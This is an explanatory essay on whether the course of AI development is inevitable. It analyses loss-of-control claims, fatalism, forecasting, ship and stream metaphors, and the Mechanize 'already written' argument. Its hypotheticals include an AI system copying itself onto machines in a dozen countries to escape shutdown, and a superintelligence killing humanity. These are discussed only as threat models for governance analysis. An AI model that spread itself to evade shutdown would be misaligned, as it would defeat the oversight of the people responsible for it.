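# Is the outcome of AI development already fixed? Inevitability, control and irreversibility

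## What it means to say that an outcome is fixed

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers both to computer systems that do work which otherwise takes human thought and to the field that builds them. The few companies that train the most capable AI models are called frontier developers. Several of them are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence would be AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. One proposed route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behavior match what its developers, or humanity at large, intend.

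In arguments about where all this leads, people often run several predictions together. Nobody can stop advanced AI, the story goes, and humans will lose control of it, and they will never get control back, and then comes ruin (or, in the cheerful version, abundance). Told quickly, it sounds like a single claim, and evidence for any part of it seems to support the whole. But there are four claims in it:

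1. Someone will build advanced AI.
2. Humans will lose control of it.
3. Nobody will be able to undo that loss.
4. The result will be good, neutral or bad.

### Why none of the four entails the next

Building advanced AI does not necessarily mean losing control of it. A company could build a system that outperforms its staff at every desk job and still be able to retrain it, restrict it or switch it off.

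Suppose an AI system copies itself onto machines in a dozen countries, and governments get rid of it by shutting down whole networks for a month. People would have lost control and then regained it, though the shutdown would have done terrible damage. So a loss of control is not necessarily permanent.

A permanent loss of control is not always bad. Parents permanently lose control of their grown children, and most of them are glad. An irreversible loss of control over AI may be less benign. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on how to respond to such events, accepts that an irreversible loss will not always bring extinction or catastrophe, but it expects most such futures to be worse than they could have been, with humanity pushed to the margins in some of them. That prediction depends on what would probably happen after the loss, not just on the loss being permanent.

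The implications do not hold in reverse either. A government with perfect control of its AI could use it to oppress its own citizens, so a bad outcome does not require a loss of control over the AI. And the claim that a loss would be permanent can be true even if no loss ever happens, just as a vase might be impossible to repair if dropped but never be dropped.

Some of the confusion comes from differing definitions of loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and leaves open whether they could recover it. The other definition, from an international scientific assessment, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Under a newer version, which *AI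 Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts, regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". People could still choose to regain control if it were extremely costly, but not if it were impossible. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risk, found the same disagreement across the literature and responded by sorting cases by degree.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers on the subject seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it to happen, because the sun will rise anyway. By the same reasoning, someone who believes that AI will bring abundance whatever anyone does believes in a future that nobody controls, even if everybody likes it. Chin and colleagues also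 point out that AI far weaker than superintelligence can cause people to lose control of things they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without any AI system gaining that control.

Because the claims are separate, anyone who asserts the whole chain has to multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that advanced AI is 90% likely, that loss of control is 60% likely if someone builds it, that the loss is 70% likely to be permanent if it happens, and that a permanent loss is 80% likely to turn out badly. Each link is more likely than not. The chain as a whole has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 30%. (This does not put the total chance of a bad result at 30%. Bad results can arrive by other routes, like the oppressive government above, and those have to be added.)

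### Likely is different from fixed

P(outcome | act) is the probability of an outcome if someone performs a given act. An outcome is *fixed* when this probability, whether high or low, is nearly the same for every act open to the people concerned, so that the difference between its highest and lowest values is close to zero.

An outcome that is 90% likely if nobody changes course but 30% likely if governments sign a treaty is very likely but not fixed, because a choice can change its probability by 60 percentage points. If an outcome is 50% likely with the treaty, without it, and under anything else anyone can think of, nobody can do anything about it, even though it is uncertain. People tend to give up when they hear "90%" and to feel they can still make a difference when they hear "50%", but in these examples they can influence only the 90% outcome.

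The probabilities have to be based on what an act *causes*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. A toss that lands heads is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but does not cause it to. Similarly, a government that signs a safety treaty was probably cautious already, so a good safety record among the signatories would partly reflect their caution and would overstate the effect of signing.

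How similar outcomes must be to count as "nearly the same" depends on the stakes. With about eight billion people alive, an act that lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. So an outcome can be nearly fixed by the standards of ordinary policy and still be well worth trying to change.

Someone who is unsure whether an outcome is fixed can still have good reason to try to change it. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that a person deciding what to do should list the ways in which the things they care about might depend on their acts, and weight each by its probability. Suppose a government thinks a treaty is equally likely to cut a risk from 90% to 30% or to leave it at 90%. Averaging the two possibilities gives a risk of 60% with the treaty, compared with 90% without it. The government's doubt halves the treaty's expected benefit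 from 60 percentage points to 30, which is still a large reduction in risk.

### The Idle Argument

The mistake of treating an outcome as fixed because it *will* happen is very old. Cicero, in *De Fato*, a dialogue of 44 BC, reports an argument that philosophers called idle, because anybody who obeyed it would never do anything. It goes like this:

- If you are fated to get over this illness, you will get over it with or without a doctor.
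- If you are fated not to get over it, you will fail to get over it with or without a doctor.
- Fate has settled on one or the other.
- So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero notes that the argument works just as well without fate, if one assumes instead that "you will recover" has been true, or false, from all eternity.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed in fate but still thought the argument was bad. He replied that your recovery and your calling a doctor may be fated together, so that you will recover *because* you call one. Similarly, if Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it makes no sense to add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", and if Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he will have an opponent.

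The Stanford Encyclopedia's account of decision theory describes a modern version of the same error. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail, so she should not study. Her argument ignores how much studying increases her chance of passing. Suppose passing is worth 100 points to her, the effort of studying subtracts 20, and her chance of passing is 80% if she studies and 50% if she does not. Studying gives her 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60 points on average, and not studying gives her 50. In general, she should study whenever the increase in her chance of passing, times the value of passing, is greater than the value she loses through the effort.

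If studying did not raise her chance of passing, she would be right that it was pointless. With a 50% chance either way, studying just loses her 20 points. The Idle Argument is therefore missing a premise, that the outcome is equally likely whatever one does, and its conclusion follows once that premise is added. Chrysippus accepted that some events are like this, such as the day of Socrates' death, which he took to be settled no matter what Socrates did. His reply therefore shows that "it will happen" is not enough to make action pointless, but it cannot show that any particular outcome is open. For AI, someone has to check whether the available actions make a difference.

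The argument also helps to separate determinism from fatalism, which people mix up. *Causal Determinism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines determinism as the thesis that, given how things stand at one time, natural law fixes how they go afterward. Fatalism is the thesis that some or all events will happen no matter what we do, though in everyday speech the word often just means resignation. In a deterministic world, the visit to the doctor has causes, and it is also one of the causes of the recovery. Without the visit, the patient might well die. A fatalist about the recovery has to believe that the patient would recover even without the visit.

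According to Cicero, the sceptic Carneades found this whole line of argument careless and attacked the Stoics differently. If earlier causes produce everything, he argued, then necessity produces everything and nothing is in our power; but something *is* in our power, so not everything happens by fate. This is a version of the problem of free will, which Chrysippus's point about the doctor does not solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* notes that his reply shows only that the Idle Argument fails to establish a problem for rational deliberation; fatalism may still pose one. Governments can make decisions about AI without solving the problem of free will, just as sick people can decide whether to call a doctor, because the options would still lead to different outcomes even if physics settled long ago which one will be chosen.

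### Forecasts that assume nobody changes course

A *default* forecast gives the probability of an outcome if nobody changes course. An *unconditional* forecast also takes into account the chance that people do change course. In the earlier example, the outcome is 90% likely by default and 30% likely under a treaty. If there is a one-in-four chance that governments sign, the unconditional probability is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%. Two experts who agree about everything can therefore give different figures, 90% and 75%, because one is giving a default forecast and the other an unconditional one. To judge whether the outcome is fixed, one needs the 30%, which neither forecast gives, because it shows how much a treaty would change the probability.

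A default forecast can stop itself from coming true. If a forecast of disaster frightens governments into signing a treaty and the disaster then doesn't happen, the forecast was not wrong, because it described what would happen without the treaty.

An unconditional forecast that comes true does not show that the outcome was fixed either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of somebody who said in 1972 that the racehorse Red Rum would win the next year's Grand National. The prediction was right, but that does not mean the horse was bound to win. Similarly, an essayist who calls the future of AI "already written" could be right about every event and still be wrong that no one could have prevented them. An outcome can also be determined without being predictable. Chaotic systems can follow strict laws and still be impossible to forecast, because tiny differences at the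 start grow into large ones later.

### Fixed for whom, and from when

The definition of "fixed" mentions the acts open to the people concerned, and different people have different acts open to them. Imagine that three companies are trying to build AGI, that each has a 90% chance of managing it within ten years, and that their chances are independent. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%. Here is what various people could do about that:

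| Who acts | What they do | Chance that someone builds AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Carry on | 99.9% |
| One engineer | Resigns, cutting her company's chance from 90% to 89.9% | 99.899% |
| One company | Stops | 99% |
| One state, home to two of the companies | Bans the work | 90% |
| All the states concerned | Ban the work together | 0% |

The engineer can do almost nothing to change whether AGI is built, but all the states together could still prevent it. The claim "AGI is inevitable" is therefore true only relative to the engineer's choices, and two people can argue about it for a long time without noticing that they have different actors in mind. The example assumes that companies decide independently, but in reality one company's decision to stop might persuade its rivals to stop too, or encourage them to speed up. It also assumes that nobody evades the ban.

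The Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard example in game theory, shows how a group can reach an outcome that none of its members wants. Two people who cannot communicate must each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Neither can influence the other's choice, so each treats it as fixed and correctly concludes that not cooperating is the better choice. As a result, neither cooperates, and both do worse than if both had cooperated.

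But an option open to everybody together may not really be open, because "all states" cannot make a decision the way one person can. Chin and colleagues hold that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, and they list being unable to come together to choose a goal as one way a group can lose control. If the states in the table cannot agree on a ban, or cannot enforce one, the 0% in the last row is not available to them, and the outcome is much closer to fixed than one would conclude from the arithmetic alone.

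Whether an outcome is fixed can also depend on time. Aristotle granted that nothing can stop a sea battle from going on while it is going on, but he denied that it must therefore have been unavoidable all along. An irreversible outcome becomes fixed from a certain date, for everyone alive after it. If humans irreversibly lost control of AI in some future year, nothing they did from then on would restore it, but people today might still have been able to prevent the loss.

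## Comparing AI development to a sinking ship or a river

A comparison can make an outcome seem fixed without anyone having to argue that it is. Comparing AI development to a sinking ship implies that the damage is already done and that people can only decide who gets a seat in the lifeboats. Comparing it to a river implies that it will reach the same outcome whatever anyone does. People who accept either comparison also accept its assumptions about who can still act and for how long.

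### What people mean by "the Titanic of AI"

William Saunders worked for three years at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, on a team whose job was to prevent harm from future AI. After resigning, he said on a podcast in 2024 that he "really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI". Saunders used to ask himself whether OpenAI was more like the Titanic or the Apollo space program, Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*. People called the Titanic unsinkable, but it did not have enough lifeboats. Apollo 13 also went badly wrong, but NASA had built in enough redundancy to bring the crew home. Saunders accepted that nobody can develop AGI with zero risk, but he wanted the company to take every reasonable precaution.

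Colin Lewis uses the ship in much the same way in *The Titanic Disaster and the Conundrum of AI Safety*, an essay in his newsletter, One Percent Rule. He blames the sinking on outdated regulations, ignored warnings and too much speed, and calls it an avoidable human disaster.

Both men are complaining about poor preparation, which would be odd if there were no time left to prepare. Neither says that the ship is already sinking. A gloomier version of the comparison, in which the hull is already breached, also assumes that something irreparable has already happened in AI development. That might be true, but showing it would require evidence about AI rather than about the Titanic.

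### When the Titanic's losses became unavoidable

Even the sinking ship comparison, the gloomier of the two, leaves more of the outcome open than it seems to. On the night of April 14, 1912, the Titanic was crossing the North Atlantic at about 22 knots. Other ships had sent warnings of ice. The wireless operator of one of them, the Californian, reported that his ship had stopped, surrounded by ice, and the Titanic's operator told him to shut up because he was busy. The Titanic hit an iceberg at about 11:40 p.m. and sank at about 2:20 the next morning.

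The *collision* was avoidable until shortly before it happened. At 22 knots a ship covers about 680 meters a minute, so by the time the lookouts saw the iceberg there was too little room to turn. But at any point earlier that evening the captain could have slowed down or taken a more southerly course.

The *sinking* became unavoidable at the collision. The ship could not stay afloat with more than four of its watertight compartments flooded, and the iceberg opened more than four. After that, nobody on board could save the ship, though it took another two hours and forty minutes to sink.

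The *number of deaths* was a different matter. There were about 2,224 people on board and lifeboat places for 1,178. Around 710 people survived (the counts vary from 706 to 724), so about 1,514 died. These deaths fall into two groups:

- 2,224 − 1,178 = 1,046 people had no place in a boat. The time to prevent that was before the ship left Southampton, by fitting more boats. The regulations, written for smaller ships, did not require them. After the collision, only another ship could have made up the shortage, and the Carpathia arrived about two hours after the sinking.
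- 1,178 − 710 = 468 places went unused, because the crew launched many of the boats partly empty. People could still have filled most of those places after the ship was past saving.

The figure of 468 is an upper limit, because the crew ran out of time to launch the last two boats properly and some passengers did not want to leave a ship that still felt solid. Even so, filling every place would have raised the number of survivors by about two-thirds. At midnight the Titanic was certain to sink, but up to 468 more people could have been saved. Anyone who concluded that there was nothing left to do would have been wrong.

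The four claims about AI may likewise have different deadlines, so it could be too late to prevent advanced AI and still possible to keep control of it. But a deadline can also come early. By midnight, nobody could add lifeboats to the Titanic. Similarly, if people ever need a reliable way to shut down a dangerous AI system, somebody will have to have built it beforehand. The need to prepare early is a better reason to build Saunders's lifeboats than to despair.

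The comparison with a sinking ship fails in at least two ways. First, the Titanic would still have sunk if everyone on board had done nothing, whereas there would be no new AI models if everyone at the frontier developers stopped working, because training them takes chips, electricity, money and thousands of people. Getting everyone to stop at once would be hard. Second, the Titanic's designer was on board and could inspect the flooding and work out that she would sink. Nobody can make a comparable inspection of AI, so anyone who says the damage is already done is giving an opinion about the future.

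### Karnofsky's ship and the stream

In Cold Takes' *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares the world to a ship and describes five ways of trying to help the people on it. Rowing means getting to the current destination faster, through science, technology and economic growth. Steering means anticipating what lies ahead and choosing a better destination. Anchoring means holding the ship where it is, equity means making relations on board fairer, and mutiny means challenging the whole way the ship is run.

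Karnofsky likes the picture because it leaves open which of the five is best, since that depends on where the ship is going and who decides. He thinks rowing has worked well for the last couple of hundred years, though he does not claim to know why, and he admits that steering has an unimpressive record. He and others have looked for cases where people foresaw a particular development more than 10 or 20 years ahead and successfully changed it, and they have not found much. He favors steering anyway because he believes a few huge events, including advanced AI, are now easier to foresee than such events used to be.

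Relying on better forecasts to steer AI development is a bet against the track record. It could be a good bet, but seeing a rock early helps a ship only if somebody can turn the wheel, and better forecasts do not give anyone the power to act on them.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity resembles "a roaring stream" flowing into a valley along the path of least resistance, rather than a ship's captain, as people imagine. In their view, barriers can delay the stream but cannot keep it from the valley floor. They support this with an argument about repeated inventions and economic incentives, which has to be judged separately from the stream comparison. All three work at Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate the whole economy.

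Here is what someone who uses each picture has to assume:

| | Sinking ship | Karnofsky's ship | Stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vessel? | Yes, and everyone on board is in danger | Yes, though some on board live better than others | One body of water, and people are part of it |
| One course? | Down | One at a time, but it can change | Down to the valley floor |
| Someone steering? | It no longer matters | Perhaps; who has that power is an open question | No |
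| Damage already done? | Yes | No | No, but the slope was there from the start |
| Time left? | Hours | Enough to prepare for what is ahead | Barriers can add some |
| A way off? | Lifeboats, for some | None mentioned | None |

Karnofsky and the Mechanize founders agree more than their metaphors suggest. Like them, he thinks the world will keep changing extraordinarily fast for at least a few decades "no matter what", which is why he has little hope for anchoring. They disagree about whether anyone can choose the direction of that change.

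Barnett and colleagues also concede more than they seem to when they allow for delay. Suppose superintelligence is certain to arrive but its date is not fixed, and researchers need five more years to learn how to align it. A five-year delay could then decide whether humans lose control. Similarly, even if a stream is certain to reach a valley, the timing matters a great deal if people are building a village there.

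An essay called *water above the ocean* responds to the stream comparison by pointing out that plenty of water sits in lakes, glaciers and clouds, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Its historical example is more persuasive. The essay argues that Britain was always going to lose its empire, but that the United States, Canada and India became independent by very different routes. In India, hundreds of thousands of people died, which was not inevitable even if independence was, and the country still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbors. Drago makes a different objection in *Technocalvinism*, arguing that people can change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up some relative to others.

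A stream can have more than one destination, even though all its water follows the path of least resistance. In Wyoming, North Two Ocean Creek splits on the Continental Divide, with one branch draining toward the Pacific and the other toward the Gulf of Mexico. Neither this creek nor a stream that ends up in one valley proves anything about AI.

### Which objections to boat comparisons apply to AI

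The political theorist Chris Armstrong thinks that others in his field should be much more careful with boat metaphors. *Lifeboats and their problems* (Armstrong, 2025) is about ecology and politics and does not discuss AI, so it takes some work to see which of his objections carry over.

His complaint about steering partly applies to AI development. He argues that nobody steers the planet as a pilot steers a boat, and that leaders who claim to steer a nation are flattering themselves. Nobody controls worldwide AI development either, but some people control parts of it. The head of a company can halt a training run, and a government can ban one inside its borders. The lack of overall control doesn't mean the outcome is fixed, because companies and governments may be able to reach agreements.

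Armstrong also points out that a boat can only move in one direction at a time, while societies are always moving in many. This is true of how people develop and use AI: one country can use it to find new medicines while its neighbor uses it to watch dissidents. But the objection fails for any outcome that everybody would share, such as extinction, and there the ship comparison fits fairly well. If a superintelligence killed every human being, Norwegians would die too, even if Norway had regulated its own companies well.

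Armstrong objects that boats are man-made and the Earth is not, meaning that we cannot make another planet if we destroy this one, whatever the cause. But AI development is as man-made as any boat, so his objection counts against comparing it to a stream, which no one built and no one could decide to stop building. His remaining general objection, that boat comparisons set humans apart from the natural world, matters a great deal for ecology but hardly at all for AI.

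Armstrong has two further complaints about lifeboats. The first is that people in a lifeboat are waiting for rescue, and humanity has nobody to wait for. This applies fully to a permanent loss of control over AI, and it makes the Titanic too optimistic a comparison, because the Carpathia rescued the Titanic's survivors. The second is that a lifeboat never has enough for everyone, so people who think in terms of lifeboats come to believe that some must die. His example is the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argued in 1975 that lifeboat situations were becoming the general human condition because the world would soon be unable to feed itself. He says that this turned out to be false, and that hunger in a rich world results from choices about distribution. Safety from AI isn't scarce either, because a method that kept AI systems under human control would protect everyone at once.

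### What talk of inevitability does to its hearers

If people hear often enough that AI is unstoppable, they may stop trying to influence it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) looked for signs of this in six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, the last of which included testimony from Saunders. Leach grouped passages from about 15 hours of recorded testimony into themes. She found three beliefs that technology companies' representatives often put forward and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies have to build it for the sake of American values.

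Leach's main evidence on inevitability is a remark by Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the experts who had called for a pause in AI development, were witnesses at the same hearing. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the situation to a gold rush, with everybody trying to get to the gold and few law enforcers around. Leach concludes that his belief in inevitability led him to dismiss any law that would slow AI down or meaningfully shape it.

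The quotation does not show that much, because Blumenthal was making a forecast about a pause and gave competition as his reason. Someone can think a pause unlikely and still want regulation. Less than two months later, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to get a license. It is also unclear whether Blumenthal learned the idea from the industry. Leach quotes both Senator Cory Booker and an executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA saying that the genie is out of the bottle, but Booker said it at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Booker may have picked it up from the industry elsewhere, or the two may have used the same cliché independently.

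The method has limits too. Leach did the coding herself, was looking for industry-dominated ways of framing the subject, and presents representative examples of each theme. This is enough to show that people in the hearings talked about AI as inevitable, but we can't tell whether the talk changed a senator's mind without knowing what the senator thought before.

She does point out a tension in the companies' position. Their representatives described AI as inevitable but also warned that heavy regulation would stifle it. If nothing can stop AI, they shouldn't need to worry about regulation. One answer is that AI might be inevitable for the world even though a particular company's lead, or America's, is fragile. But then a senator learns very little about what American law can do from hearing that AI is inevitable.

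Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, examines how company leaders write about AGI. He did a close reading of two essays from the autumn of 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic. Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

- The author distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions.
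- He presents AGI as the next step in a history that was already heading there.
- He admits to risks without letting them alter the optimistic conclusion.
- He describes a future that seems to need companies like his, while hardly mentioning that they are companies.

Altman describes AI development as if it came about the way a river reaches the sea. He lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and then writes of "the path to the Intelligence Age". He sums up decades of research, investment and rivalry in three words: "deep learning worked". Barkett objects that this makes a series of decisions look like something that simply happened.

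Barkett's argument is stronger for Altman than for Amodei. The passage he cites from Amodei, about where humanity "was already headed", concerns democracy and the rule of law, and Amodei introduces it with the words "if not inevitably". Barkett tends to treat such qualifications as part of the sales technique. His test is whether an admission of doubt narrows the claims that follow, but applying it takes judgment, and a reader who likes the essays will probably judge differently. He also has only two essays and no comparable company that writes differently, so he cannot be very confident that a company's position in the industry produces the style.

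Barkett acknowledges that his method cannot show how readers respond. That would take a different kind of study, such as one that gave randomly chosen people an essay either with or without the claim that AI is inevitable, then asked both groups about a proposed law. Without such evidence, we can reasonably suspect that inevitability talk discourages people, but we can't say how much. It could plausibly influence AI companies too, since a developer that believes its rivals will never stop has less reason to stop.

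Anyone who worries about this effect is assuming that the outcome of AI development isn't strictly inevitable. If a speech can weaken a law that would have changed how companies develop AI, then a different speech could have led to different AI.

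## The essay that says the future of AI is already written

Barnett and colleagues base their stream comparison on the claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone now chooses. They conclude that AI that can fully replace human workers is inevitable, and that people can only choose whether to speed it up or wait for someone else to build it.

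They have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Mechanize sells training environments, which are simulated tasks on which AI models practice doing people's jobs, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. The argument still deserves an answer on its merits. It has seven steps:

1. Every invention depends on earlier ones, so technologies can arrive only in certain orders.
2. Once the earlier inventions exist, somebody soon makes the next one, and often several people do so independently.
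3. Societies with no contact end up with similar technologies, because a problem often has only one efficient solution.
4. Attempts to do without a technology fail when it offers a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else can provide.
5. Full automation offers that kind of advantage.
6. So somebody will automate virtually all human jobs, whatever anyone else does.
7. Full automation is also desirable, so people should hurry it along.

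Drago points out that the claim narrows from technology in general to technologies that give their users a decisive advantage.

### How much the order of inventions leaves open

Nobody could build a telescope before people learned to grind lenses, or light a house with electricity before they learned to generate it. Such dependencies rule out fewer orders of invention than one might expect. Four inventions can arrive in 24 orders, and six remain if lenses must come before telescopes and generators before electric light. Two separate lines of five inventions, in which each invention needs the one before it, can arrive in 252 orders.

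Drago gives the example of computer security, where he sees no reason in principle why attack tools must come before defense tools. In AI, one line of research makes systems more capable and another makes them easier to control. The second depends partly on the first, because researchers need capable systems to study. But we can't tell which line will be ahead when it matters just from the fact that inventions build on earlier ones. If capability research is usually ahead, that is because companies can sell its results, and companies respond to laws and prices.

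### What independent discovery shows

In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminum by dissolving aluminum oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain in April. Barnett and colleagues cite the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who thought that scientific discoveries were normally made by several people independently, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

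Hall and Héroult's independent discoveries are good evidence that no particular inventor was necessary. If Hall had become a clergyman, the world would have had cheap aluminum at about the same time. The discoveries are much weaker evidence that nobody's choices mattered, because inventors who work independently still depend on the same conditions. Neither man could have made aluminum on an industrial scale without powerful generators, so a decision that affected the supply of electricity would have changed things for both.

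In AI, one of those shared conditions is computing power. Barnett and colleagues infer from the chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue that the computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. They offer this as an example of invention following quickly once its prerequisites exist. But the prerequisite here was a huge quantity of chips, which companies had to buy and governments could have taxed, subsidized or restricted.

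A list of simultaneous discoveries also leaves out the inventions that nobody made when they could have. Drago mentions the machine that Greeks built in the second century BC to track the heavens. Nobody made anything so complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD, some 1,500 years later, although the original shows that it was possible. Such a machine may have had little economic value, but if that explains the gap, then inventions arrive soon after they become possible only when someone stands to gain from them.

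Even when an invention is imminent, much about it can remain undecided. On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice of an almost identical design on the same day. The patent office recorded Bell's application as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. Barnett and colleagues use the story to show that the telephone was coming anyway, and they are right. But that morning it was still undecided who would own it. Bell got the patent, and the company built on it dominated American telephony for about a century. Similarly, two companies about to build the same AI system could differ greatly in how safe they make it, what they charge for it and how they treat its users.

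### Whether separate societies end up in the same place

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list features the two societies still shared, including irrigated farming, cities built on grids, the number zero, currency, hereditary nobles, tax officials and professional armies. (Spain got zero from India by way of Arab mathematicians rather than inventing it independently.) They compare these similarities to the separate evolution of camera-like eyes in vertebrates and octopuses.

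The differences are just as easy to list. The Spanish had ocean-going ships, steel and guns, and with help from local allies and smallpox they took the Aztec capital within about two years. The Aztecs might eventually have developed all three technologies, but the Spanish conquered them first. Two societies can be heading for the same inventions and still have very different fates because one is a few centuries ahead.

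Barnett and colleagues also list the wheel among the technologies that separate civilizations invented. Drago replies that people in Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but never on carts, even though the Maya built a road more than sixty miles long. Some historians say this was because they had no animals to pull carts. Drago disagrees, because people can push wheelbarrows and because the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He concludes that either societies choose which technologies to pursue or the best technology does not always win.

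Another possibility is that carts weren't better there. A llama that can pull a cart along a modern road might have been useless at it on a steep Andean track. If so, the missing carts are an example of people using whatever works locally, as Barnett and colleagues would predict.

Movable type is a better example for their critics. Chinese printers had it centuries before Gutenberg, but a script with thousands of characters made it laborious to use, and it changed China much less than it later changed Europe. Someone who believes that technological paths converge can answer that Chinese typesetting is easy now that computers do it. The two paths did converge over a thousand years, but for the many generations who lived in between, the technology they had depended on where they were born.

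Drago objects that the theory can never be wrong if its supporters can always wait longer. He makes a similar objection about advantage, because whenever people do without a technology, supporters can say that its advantage must not have been decisive. To make the theory testable, they would have to say in advance how large an advantage counts and how long they would wait. Barnett and colleagues do neither. They discount human cloning, which nobody has developed, as a counterexample, partly on the grounds that it has been feasible for only about one generation.

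### When bans fail

Barnett and colleagues accept that people can restrict a technology if a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price, which is how they explain the heavy regulation of nuclear power. They argue that no one can hold out against a technology with a unique and immediate benefit, and cite the spread of nuclear weapons. They also cite three other cases. Catholic monarchs tried to control printing through licenses and censorship but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet.

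In these three cases, governments were trying to stop the spread of a technology that already existed and was fairly easy to copy. Preventing someone from building a technology is a different task. Training a frontier AI model takes a vast number of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are much harder to hide than a printing press. The failure to contain encryption is therefore weak evidence about whether governments could stop a training run. It is more relevant to what might happen if somebody stole a finished model and posted it online.

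The governments in these examples also had rivals who wanted the technology and hadn't agreed to restrict it. Britain's rivals, for instance, had good reason to welcome smugglers. An agreement among all the countries able to build advanced AI would be harder to get, but it wouldn't have that weakness. Economic incentives also don't always spread a technology quickly. China's rulers kept silk-making from spreading westward for centuries, even though anyone who learned the secret could have made a fortune.

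Some critics of the essay are more hopeful and argue that humanity can get better at acting together. Reconnaissance satellites allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to count each other's missile launchers, so they could make agreements that neither would otherwise have trusted. Better ways to verify what is running in a data center might make similar agreements possible for AI. But if building institutions capable of steering technology takes a century and automating the economy takes 20 years, the institutions will come too late.

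### Whether full automation is irresistible

Barnett and colleagues argue that AI that replaces people would beat AI that assists them, using room cleaning as an example. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but if a robot can do the whole job, a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with no workers.

Simple arithmetic strengthens the essay's argument. Suppose a project consists of tasks that must be done one after another, and a person must do 5% of the work while AI does the other 95% in no time. The project then goes 20 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.05), and only removing the person can make it go faster. So as AI gets better, keeping people involved slows a project down by a larger factor.

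But how much pressure this puts on a country depends on its rivals. A country with a twentyfold speedup will fall behind a rival that has removed the limit, but not one that has kept it. The argument also relies on the AI doing what its owner wants. A government gains no military advantage from a system it cannot control. It might build one anyway out of a false belief about its own interests, but better evidence could change its mind.

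Drago thinks people can create a substitute for full automation. Solar power was too expensive to compete with coal until governments subsidized it and manufacturers learned to make panels cheaply by making a lot of them. Barnett and colleagues treat the availability of substitutes as a fact about a technology, but people made solar power a substitute on purpose because they disliked coal. Drago wants the same to happen with AI that helps people work, such as models that learn one person's knowledge and act for that person alone. He also has a commercial interest, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building such models.

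Drago admits that he can't guarantee his plan will work. Solar power was an easier case because a kilowatt-hour is equally useful whether it comes from coal or sunlight. But a worker with an AI assistant would have to keep up with a system that runs without waiting for human input.

He also argues that AI depends on a very small number of talented people, who could choose to build something else. By his account, one researcher turned down a billion dollars from Meta. But Meta then reportedly added another five hundred million and the researcher accepted, so the story is at least as good an example of how money can sway these people.

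### How a delay could change the result

The delay that Barnett and colleagues concede could be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on what else happens in the meantime.

Suppose full automation is certain to arrive in eight years, and a reliable way to control the AI systems involved is certain to arrive within 20 years, with any time in that period equally likely. The chance that the control method comes first is 8/20, or 40%. If governments delay automation by four years, the chance rises to 12/20, or 60%. Governments can therefore change which invention is likely to come first, even though both are inevitable.

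This works only if research on control continues during the delay. If researchers can learn to control advanced systems only by working with them, postponing the systems also postpones the solution, and the chance stays at 40%. It would then be better to put more money and talent into control. If doing so halved the time the research might take, so that the method was equally likely to arrive at any point in the next 10 years, the chance of having it before automation would be 8/10, or 80%, without any delay. These numbers are invented, but the claim that full automation is inevitable is compatible with any of them.

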